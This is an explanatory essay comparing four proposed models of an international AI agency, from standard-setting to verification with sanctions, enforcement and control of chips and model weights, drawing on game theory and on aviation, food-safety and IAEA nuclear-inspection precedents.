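# Four models of an international AI agency: setting standards, verifying with sanctions, enforcing, and controlling dangerous AI materials

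## What an international AI agency would do, and how the four models differ

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation that governments would set up to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence systems across borders. As of December 2026, the international bodies that deal with AI advise governments, convene them and promote cooperation, but none can inspect a developer or punish a state. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists no initiatives under compliance mechanisms in its overview of current efforts, *Global Governance of AI*.

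UN Secretary-General António Guterres is among those now calling for something stronger. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged member states to agree by 2027 on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Two months earlier, a candidate for his post had asked for rules like those on nuclear weapons, according to an Agence France-Presse story in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

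An agency overseeing AI might only publish guidelines, or it might have the power to switch off a data centre. Proposals for an agency fall roughly into four models, in rising order of power. Under the standards model, the agency writes safety rules and leaves the rest to states. Under the verification model, it also checks who complies, and states punish those who do not. Under the enforcement model, the agency can itself compel compliance. Under the control model, it holds the dangerous inputs and is the only body allowed to develop the most dangerous AI. In all four models, the agency is separate from both the companies that build AI and the individual states whose conduct it judges.

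### Why states might want a third party

The usual argument for an international AI agency starts from harm that crosses borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that AI systems have already reinvented dangerous chemicals, and that malicious users anywhere could turn such abilities into weapons. National regulation may therefore fail to protect even the country that adopts it. The French AI safety centre CeSIA similarly argues that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so strict American rules would leave developers elsewhere free to build something that affects everyone.

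This shows that states have a stake in each other's rules, but they could agree to regulate AI without creating an agency. Competition makes that difficult. A government that restrains its own developers takes on the whole burden, while every country shares the added safety, and Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. Each government wants to know that its rivals are restraining their developers too, but has little reason to take their word for it. An outside body can supply information that both sides believe.

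*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* starts from the premise that international cooperation takes considerable resources and that many AI issues can be handled without it. The paper lists four things that push states to cooperate: harms that spill across borders, companies that move to wherever the rules are loosest, governments with unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for national systems to work together. These call for rather different agencies. Getting national systems to work together mostly requires states to agree on a common approach. Cross-border harms and companies moving to looser jurisdictions are harder to address, because somebody profits from them.

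### Two games, and the powers each calls for

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes this difference using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other. Suppose two states, A and B, must each pick a format, X or Y, for reporting AI safety test results. The illustrative payoffs below list A's first, and higher numbers are better.

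| | B picks X | B picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks X** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A picks Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both states use X, a state that switches to Y sees its payoff drop from 3 to 1, so neither has to monitor the other. An agency for this problem needs experts and a way to publish standards, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give a large role to professional bodies and rules without legal force. They add that fairness requires giving small states a voice, because whoever moves first can impose a standard on the rest, much as the United States shapes aviation safety by keeping out airlines that fall short of its own rules.

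By contrast, if two sides face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to restrain their own AI developers or race, each gains by racing, whatever the other does.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Writing the rule better would not change these numbers. For this game, Emery-Xu and colleagues think explicit rewards and sanctions may be necessary, with strong states or international bodies to apply them.

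Suppose inspectors catch a racing state with probability *p*, and a state they catch loses *S*. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 − *pS* on average, so restraint is the better choice if *pS* > 2. (Against a rival that races, *pS* > 1 is enough.) If the chance of detection is one half, the penalty must exceed 4, which is most of what the state hoped to gain by cheating. Neither detection nor punishment deters racing without the other, but different bodies can hold the two powers.

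The calculation also assumes that the penalty can be imposed. States usually enforce agreements by threatening to retaliate later, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that with a sufficiently powerful AI, a single breach might put the violator beyond retaliation. *S* would then shrink towards zero for the state with the most to gain from cheating. The remaining options are to stop the forbidden project before it finishes or to prevent any state from starting one, which in the table means deleting the option to race. This is the basic argument for the enforcement and control models. It depends heavily on how long a lead in AI lasts, because sanctions can probably still hurt a state that is only a few months ahead. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues observed that competitors often reproduced an AI advance within months, but they doubted that this would continue once AI systems produce insights that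 compound on one another.

States are probably in both games, on different questions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect competition to dominate at the frontier, because nearly all current AI rests on the same techniques, so commercial advances carry over quickly into military ones, and because states will want to turn AI-driven growth into power. However, a government that expected a race by any state to end in catastrophe for everyone, itself included, would not see a 5 in the table and would not want to defect. Shared fear of this kind seems to lower the temptation to cheat, but each government would still need to check on its rival, because it could not be sure the rival saw things the same way. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with alarm that artificial superintelligence would kill all people, and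 its preamble still rests the treaty's stability on the ability to verify that every party complies.

### What an agency could get hold of

An agency that does more than publish standards needs something it can count, inspect or withhold. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, involves a few things that might qualify.

Developers make such a system by training it. A program works through an enormous amount of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the system performs well. The computing power this takes is called compute, and the total for a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Governments often learn what a system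 can do only after training, but a developer can estimate the compute in advance. This is the reason for compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. By 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny.

Model weights are hard to control because, once training ends, they are a file that a thief can copy. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it, so many more people could operate a stolen frontier model than could build one. Chips are easier to control. In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, describes compute as physical, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that a chip cannot be in two places, a supplier can refuse to sell it, and a regulator can count it. In 2023 one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, made the vast majority of advanced AI chips, using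 designs from a few companies such as Nvidia and Google. TSMC depended on lithography machines from an industry that the Dutch firm ASML leads. An advanced lithography machine costs about $200 million and takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and 3 cargo planes to ship.

Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, against 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters restrict. A step with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it controls the steps that follow. By number of suppliers, chips look easier to control than nuclear technology. But control gets harder over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many others can later afford an ability that only giant firms can afford today.

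Dangerous AI materials are the things someone could use to make or run dangerous AI: advanced chips, the machines that make them, model weights and some algorithms.

### Four questions that separate the models

The models differ in who writes the rule, who checks compliance, who punishes a breach and who holds the materials.

| Model | Who writes the rule? | Who checks? | Who punishes? | Who holds the materials? |
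|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards** | The agency | Each state, if it chooses | Each state, under its own law | Developers and states |
| **Verification** | States by treaty; the agency fills in detail | The agency | States, with sanctions agreed in advance | Developers and states |
| **Enforcement** | States by treaty; the agency fills in detail | The agency | The agency, by binding orders it can make effective | Developers and states, subject to those orders |
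| **Control** | States by treaty; the agency runs its own facilities | The agency, mainly looking for secret rivals | The agency, with states behind it | The agency |

A company that starts an unreported training run above the agreed compute threshold would face a different response under each model. Under the standards model, the run breaks a published rule, and the company's own government decides whether to act. Under the verification model, the agency's inspectors confirm and report the breach, and other states then cut off chip exports or apply whatever penalty the treaty sets. Under the enforcement model, the agency orders the company to stop and has some way to compel it, perhaps because large runs cannot proceed without the agency's key. Under the control model, the company should never have had so many chips, and the agency does not need to know what the run was for.

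The most important difference among the models is between verification and enforcement. A verification agency detects violations and leaves states to punish them. Its usual template is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose core powers include inspecting facilities and verifying non-proliferation, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). In the arithmetic above, the agency determines *p* and governments determine *S*. But governments may hesitate to punish a violation or may protect a friendly state, and agreeing on the penalty in advance reduces that risk without eliminating it. An enforcement agency removes the risk by compelling the offender directly, which requires an authority over its members that states rarely grant.

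Emery-Xu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but use different names. Their "technology caps" match the verification model, since a third party may monitor states but has no authority to terminate or disrupt anything they do. Their "International Verification" belongs with the enforcement model because it gives an international body some control over development itself, for instance by making large training runs impossible without its permission.

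A more powerful agency may need to do less inspection. An agency with a monopoly, such as the one the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, would not have to inspect other people's data centres to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues list less invasive monitoring as an advantage of a monopoly, though it might reduce national sovereignty.

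### Other ways of dividing the field

The four models are ordered by how much power the agency has, while other authors sort the proposals by different criteria. Hendrycks's textbook has a fairly similar scheme, but it sorts partly by whom the rules govern. It suggests certifying national regulators for civilian AI, and choosing among non-proliferation (with norms of use), verification, and monopoly for military AI. The non-proliferation option may not involve an agency at all, since a few states can run export controls by themselves.

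Ho and colleagues distinguish four institutions by function: a commission that builds scientific consensus, an organisation that sets standards and may monitor compliance, a collaborative that develops frontier AI and spreads access to it, and a joint safety research project. Only the standards organisation would regulate. In their summary table, they assign it functions from writing norms to controlling inputs, almost the full range of powers that the four models separate.

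*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), the widest survey, reviews 49 proposals under seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus and norms, coordination of policy, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits. Several of these have little to do with restraining anyone. The enforcement category is very broad and includes bodies with different amounts of power, such as IAEA-style inspectorates, a proposed global watchdog with authority to intercept and halt unlawful projects, and the Atomic Development Authority of the early nuclear age, which was never created.

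Belfield also proposes four institutions, but as parts of one design. Domestic regulators would oversee frontier training runs, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the regulators. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to any state whose regime the agency had not certified, and the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together in a public-private project. Most of this is the verification model with a strong sanction. The joint project is closer to the control model, but an alliance would hold the materials instead of a third party.

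Proposals often combine these models. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose an international organisation that sets standards and certifies whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, against them. States would enforce the standards by restricting trade with jurisdictions that fail. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" vary, but according to an article in Lawfare, they generally combine safety standards and monitoring with a promise to share the benefits of AI. One such proposal, made in 2023 by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and colleagues, would let an international authority inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers deploy them. Inspections and audits fit the verification model. Restricting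 deployment also fits it if governments carry out the restriction, but an authority that could impose it on an unwilling developer would be an enforcement agency.

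## An agency that sets safety standards

Supporters of the standards model see the agency's lack of power as its main advantage. A government that joins keeps its own regulators and secrets, and can decline a rule it dislikes. Ho and colleagues expect consensus to get harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, so an agency that does no monitoring should be the easiest to create.

It could also start soon, because governments would not first have to agree on what inspectors may see or which sanctions follow a breach. Experts could begin with subjects that states already mostly agree on, such as reporting accidents, and leave the harder ones for later. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) favours this kind of domain-by-domain approach to an international AI framework.

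Companies also have a reason to want common standards, because a developer that sells in thirty countries could face thirty sets of tests, some of them contradictory. Ho and colleagues warn that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, so common standards could bring AI to some countries sooner. Small regulators would also not have to work out for themselves which precautions a frontier model needs.

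Even people who want a much stronger agency have a reason to start with standards, because inspectors need agreed criteria for judging compliance. Nuclear inspectors use an agreed figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state could make a bomb. If a treaty banned unsafe AI models without defining a test for safety, two inspectors could interpret the same results differently, and the accused government would dispute any unfavorable interpretation.

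### How a standard gains force

Experts draft a standard, which is voluntary at first. It gains some force when states adopt it together, more when governments copy it into national law, and most when countries that ignore it lose trade. Civil aviation standards have gone through all these stages.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, works under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Panels of specialists draft a standard on, say, pilot licences. A commission of aviation experts reviews the draft and consults governments, and then the ICAO Council, made up of a few dozen elected states, adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object, so ICAO can update its rules without asking members to ratify a new treaty each time.

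Members can still legally depart from a standard if they disclose it. Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state that cannot comply with a standard, or prefers a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members. States have often filed late or not at all, so the record has gaps. Members have to recognise foreign pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the issuing country's requirements meet the ICAO minimum, and the airlines of a country that falls short may lose access to foreign airports. ICAO also audits how well governments oversee aviation, so it partly fits the verification model too.

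An AI agency could copy the notification rule. A government might declare, for example, that it does not require developers to test a model before using it internally. Other governments would know about the gap and could demand extra tests on models from that country.

International food standards gained their force from a trade agreement, decades after the first ones were written. Two UN agencies, for food and for health, set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write standards on matters such as pesticide residues and additives. Governments were at first free to adopt or ignore them. In 1995, the new World Trade Organization (WTO) came with an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health that names Codex as the reference for food. If a government's import rules conform to a Codex standard, WTO judges presume that they are lawful. A government that wants stricter rules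 has to justify them scientifically, usually with a risk assessment. The agreement gave Codex no new powers, but a country could now lose a trade dispute over one of its standards.

The European Union banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, but Codex voted in 1995, by 33 to 29 with 7 abstentions, to adopt standards that permitted several of those hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that it was not based on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the WTO then allowed the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European trade a year.

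WTO law acts against rules that restrict trade too much, so it exposed countries with stricter food safety rules to legal challenge. A country with lax food safety at home breaks no WTO rule, although its exporters still have to satisfy foreign regulators. If governments copied this arrangement for AI without changing it, a cautious country might have to justify exceeding the international standard. To prevent that, governments would need to state in writing that the standard is a minimum. Giving standards legal weight also makes drafting them more political. In 2012 Codex adopted a limit for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

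There are also legal difficulties. The WTO's main agreements on technical rules cover goods, but an AI model may count as a service because customers usually reach it over the internet. In December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body also lost the quorum it needs to hear cases. Trade pressure on AI would therefore probably have to come from governments setting conditions for entry to their own markets, as they do with airlines.

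### What a frontier AI standard would contain

Such a standard would centre on risk thresholds, which describe what a model must not be able to do unless its developer takes extra precautions. Examples might include giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack without human guidance. A compute threshold is cruder and mainly helps identify which models to examine. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the level at which risks from their models would become intolerable. Each company chose its own level, but an international standard would replace these with common ones.

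Evaluations are the tests that show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A standard would have to specify when developers run them (before release, or already before internal use), how much access outside testers get, and how hard the testers try. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed. A tester who tries 50 times has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Both could report honestly, but the first would probably call the model safe and the second would probably call it dangerous. So the standard has to state the number of attempts and which tools the model may use.

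Standards could also cover the security of model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can often retrain it to remove its safeguards, so an evaluation of the safeguarded version is much less useful if the weights are easy to steal. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels of protection, from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable states. A standard could tie these levels to the risk thresholds, so that more dangerous models require stronger protection. Ho and colleagues would also include training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, and monitoring after release for unforeseen risks.

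Ho and colleagues would have an Advanced AI Governance Organization set standards and give states technical and financial help in applying them. Its members could be governments alone or governments together with companies and civil society. Without its optional monitoring role, the organization fits the standards model. One of their precedents is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes rules against money laundering. Many states outside FATF apply its rules because they think it is in their interest. That is encouraging for a standards agency, but FATF also publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere pay attention to them, so states comply partly to stay off the lists.

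National AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, could write standards together without a new organisation. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU linked their institutes through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The institutes run the same tests on the same model, find out why their results differ and settle on a method, which each can then recommend to its own government. Their first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The exercise was useful practice in comparing methods, but the institutes were still far from agreeing on a test of whether a model would help users with weapons.

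The network is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members. China was not a founding member. Its nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association pivotal to how China governs frontier AI. A common standard would also require the network and China to compare methods.

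### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The UN has two AI bodies, both created by the General Assembly in 2025. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year on research into AI's risks and benefits. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, so the panel cannot issue standards. It resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues also proposed, modeled on the UN's climate panel. They doubted that such a commission would reach consensus easily, because it would have far less research to draw on than the climate panel, whose assessment had 234 authors and used 14,000 papers.

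*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel released a preliminary report at the first meeting of the UN's other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. A later brief from the panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages of Africa and the Caribbean. Standard-writers could use this finding straight away. A model that passes a safety test in English could fail it in a creole, so an international standard would have to name the languages in which developers test.

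The Global Dialogue is a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Every country can speak there, but the forum makes no binding decisions. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never before taken part in a discussion on AI.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is newer and has a founding treaty, which representatives of 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The treaty establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standard-setting for European standards bodies, describes WAICO's structure in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A Council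 takes decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and the Council can set up working groups as needed.

WAICO's priorities are to build AI capacity, to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's role. Writing safety rules for frontier developers is not among them. A working group could still take up the subject, since the organisation also aims to promote safe and trustworthy AI.

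Membership has grown quickly. 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members on 9 November. China's legislature had ratified the agreement three days earlier, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to ratify it, and the ministry was still promising to get the organisation running.

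The multilateral AI Risk Management Framework that Guterres requested at the Barbados summit comes closer to a standards agency than anything that exists. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage all this alone. The framework would go beyond setting standards if its independent overseers could demand access to a developer's models.

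News reports differ on how firm the request was. In allAfrica's version, which comes from the UN's news service, Guterres asked states to begin discussions. In Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged them to develop the framework within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline and describes a modest starting point, in which countries first agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. A framework on that scale seems possible within a year if it stays general, but agreeing on thresholds and test methods for frontier models would probably take longer.

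Guterres repeated the call to the Security Council the day after the summit, but he leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. Interest among governments has grown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. But they do not all want the same thing. The summit's Call to Action includes a request for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. A standards agency that offered these countries only rules would leave out much of what they want.

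### Slow drafting, rival bodies and states that ignore the rules

Standards take time to write, and AI changes quickly. A typical ICAO standard applies about two years after its first review. Suppose an AI agency decides to require special tests for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, because a worrying ability first appears at about that level. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling tenfold every two years, a developer could produce the same ability with 10²⁵ FLOP by the time the standard applied, and the standard would not cover that training run. To keep up, the threshold would have to fall by about two thirds every year.

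Ho and colleagues suggest that the agency work with faster expert bodies and use expedited procedures, and that a small group of frontier states deal with the most urgent risks first. Drafters can also base rules on what a model can do, since these go out of date more slowly than rules about how much compute went into it. The agency could name the dangerous ability in the standard and let experts revise the tests every few months. This answers a good part of the objection, but the standard then depends heavily on the tests, and the agency cannot standardise a test that nobody has invented yet. A late rule may also be impossible to apply to models that are already out, because a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Ho and colleagues note that models at the frontier a year ago are now widely available.

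The worry about rival bodies has become more concrete since WAICO appeared. Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system and links it to Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. Kenya is the only founding member of the safety institutes' network that is also on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

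In the two-state coordination game, a mismatch should not last, because either state gains by switching to the other's format. With many states, a mismatch can last. For example, a country might do 70% of its AI business with a bloc using format X and 30% with a bloc using format Y. If each match scores 3 and each mismatch scores 1, as before, staying with X is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, while moving alone to Y is worth 1.6. The country therefore keeps X, even though a single format would give everybody 3. Smaller clubs agree faster, but Ho and colleagues warn that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

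A split may do limited damage. WAICO's work so far concerns access to AI more than safety, and Guterres, who attended the signing, welcomed it. If one set of rules is simply stricter than the other, a developer can satisfy both by following the stricter set. A split would be dangerous if each bloc accepted only its own tests and a developer could pick the more lenient bloc. Common test methods would make that harder, and technical institutes can probably agree on them even while their governments disagree about who should be in charge.

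The objection that nothing stops a state from ignoring the rules is harder to answer. Supporters reply that restricting market access can take the place of sanctions. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse imports of AI from countries without the agency's certification, or limit access to AI technology and computing resources to countries that take part. Politicians have begun to suggest similar conditions. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can access markets. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted sales to require that buyers be able to cut off a model in an emergency.

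How much pressure this creates depends on the buyer. An airport that turns away one unsafe airline has many others to choose from, but a country that refuses the leading AI models may have to use much worse ones. Barbados alone could hardly make an American or Chinese developer change its training methods, but the EU or a large group of smaller countries might.

Trade pressure also works only on companies that want to sell. ICAO and Codex deal with aircraft and food, which do most of their harm abroad after crossing a border where an official can stop them. A frontier model can be dangerous before anybody sells it, because someone could steal the weights or the developer could use it in harmful ways. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gained 2 by racing against a restrained rival, so losing foreign markets would deter it only if they were worth more than 2. They may well be worth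 that much to a government that mainly wants its companies to earn money abroad. A government that wants a military advantage has much less to lose, and it could train its model in secret without applying for a certificate.

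## An agency that verifies and triggers sanctions

A government that trains a model in secret will not apply for a certificate, so someone has to inspect. A verification agency carries out the inspections and leaves states to punish violations.

The main argument for this arrangement is that rivals may believe a neutral finding when they would not believe each other. Suppose the United States accuses China of an unreported training run. American intelligence may be right, but China will deny the charge, and Brazil or India has no good way of telling who is lying. Both know that American companies would gain from sanctions on a competitor whether or not the charge was true. A report from third-party inspectors who have been inside the data centre gives other countries a better reason to join the sanctions. It also lets an innocent state clear itself, which it can hardly do by denying the charge.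 *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to a lift company's inspections, which people trust more than checks made only by the owner of the house.

States also give up fairly little. They let inspectors in, but no foreign official can switch off a data centre, and each government carries out its own sanctions. Most countries have accepted a similar arrangement for nuclear material.

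### How nuclear inspectors reach a finding

A state without nuclear weapons starts by declaring its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Each facility then keeps accounts, and inspectors check whether they balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 516 kg, then 4 kg is unaccounted for, half of the 8 kg from which a state could make a bomb. Somebody may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly off. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

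Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras, so that they know what happened to the material between visits. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge, and if inspectors lose it, they have to rebuild their accounts of the material. How often they visit depends on the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to obtain the forbidden capability once it starts cheating. Inspectors need to check separated plutonium roughly once a month, while about once a year can be enough for uranium that still needs a lot of enrichment.

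If the agency finds a violation, it refers the matter to governments. Under the IAEA's statute, the Director General must report non-compliance to the Board of Governors (Fisher, 2023). The Board should call on the state to comply, and it must report the case to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency itself can impose only slight penalties, such as suspending its technical help. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

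The IAEA's Board consists of 35 governments and finds a state in non-compliance by majority vote, with no vetoes. This makes the Board political, even if the inspectors are neutral. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. That was defensible because the amounts were tiny and South Korea cooperated, but the Board might have treated a country with fewer friends among its members more harshly. An AI agency would need to decide early whether experts or governments vote on its findings.

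### How the inspectors' powers grew

When the IAEA started work in 1957, it could inspect only what states chose to place under its supervision, often in return for nuclear assistance. Belfield notes that its first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty also restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with safeguards, so a country that wants nuclear power has a reason to let inspectors in. Governments agreed on a model text for these inspections only in the early 1970s.

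The treaty does not oblige the five states that already had nuclear weapons to accept such inspections. All five had an interest in keeping the bomb from other states, so they were glad to support an agency that inspected those states. The IAEA is a much weaker precedent for inspecting frontier AI, because the leading powers would be the main states to inspect.

Iraq exposed a gap in the system. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors who regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at the same site. The accounts had balanced because the programme mostly used uranium that Iraq had never declared.

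The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main response. A state that accepts it also declares activities that the older agreements left out, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at a day's notice or less, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. The agency also began to consider intelligence from governments. According to Trager and colleagues, only a few staff members see this material, they sign nondisclosure agreements, and the agency checks the claims for itself. The intelligence helps the agency find secret sites, but it also gives the states with the best spies some influence over where inspectors look.

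The Protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had the Protocol. The agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA 2025). That year, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, nearly half, it could confirm this only for declared material, so even with its extra powers it was unwilling to rule out secret material there.

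### Iraq again, North Korea and Iran

In March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and no such programme turned up. The inspectors' reports helped France and Germany justify staying out of the war, but the neutral finding did not restrain the United States, which had already decided to invade.

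North Korea let IAEA inspectors in from 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which only urged it to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme that month, more than thirteen years after the Board's finding. Inspectors went back for a while but have had no access since 2009. The IAEA's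 *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return among the agency's aims.

Iran's case is longer and has not ended. In 2002 an opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities. When Iran did not comply, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The first sanctions came more than four years after the revelation. The sanctions probably helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left the deal anyway in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded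 the limits.

On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The text quoted by MyJoyOnline refers to Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The Board did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb, because refusing to cooperate with inspectors is itself a breach. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, or a state could avoid adverse findings by keeping inspectors out.

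Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. The IAEA assumes 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, so the stock could supply about ten bombs if enriched further.

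In September 2026, the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. By 19 November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) says their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they also have not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

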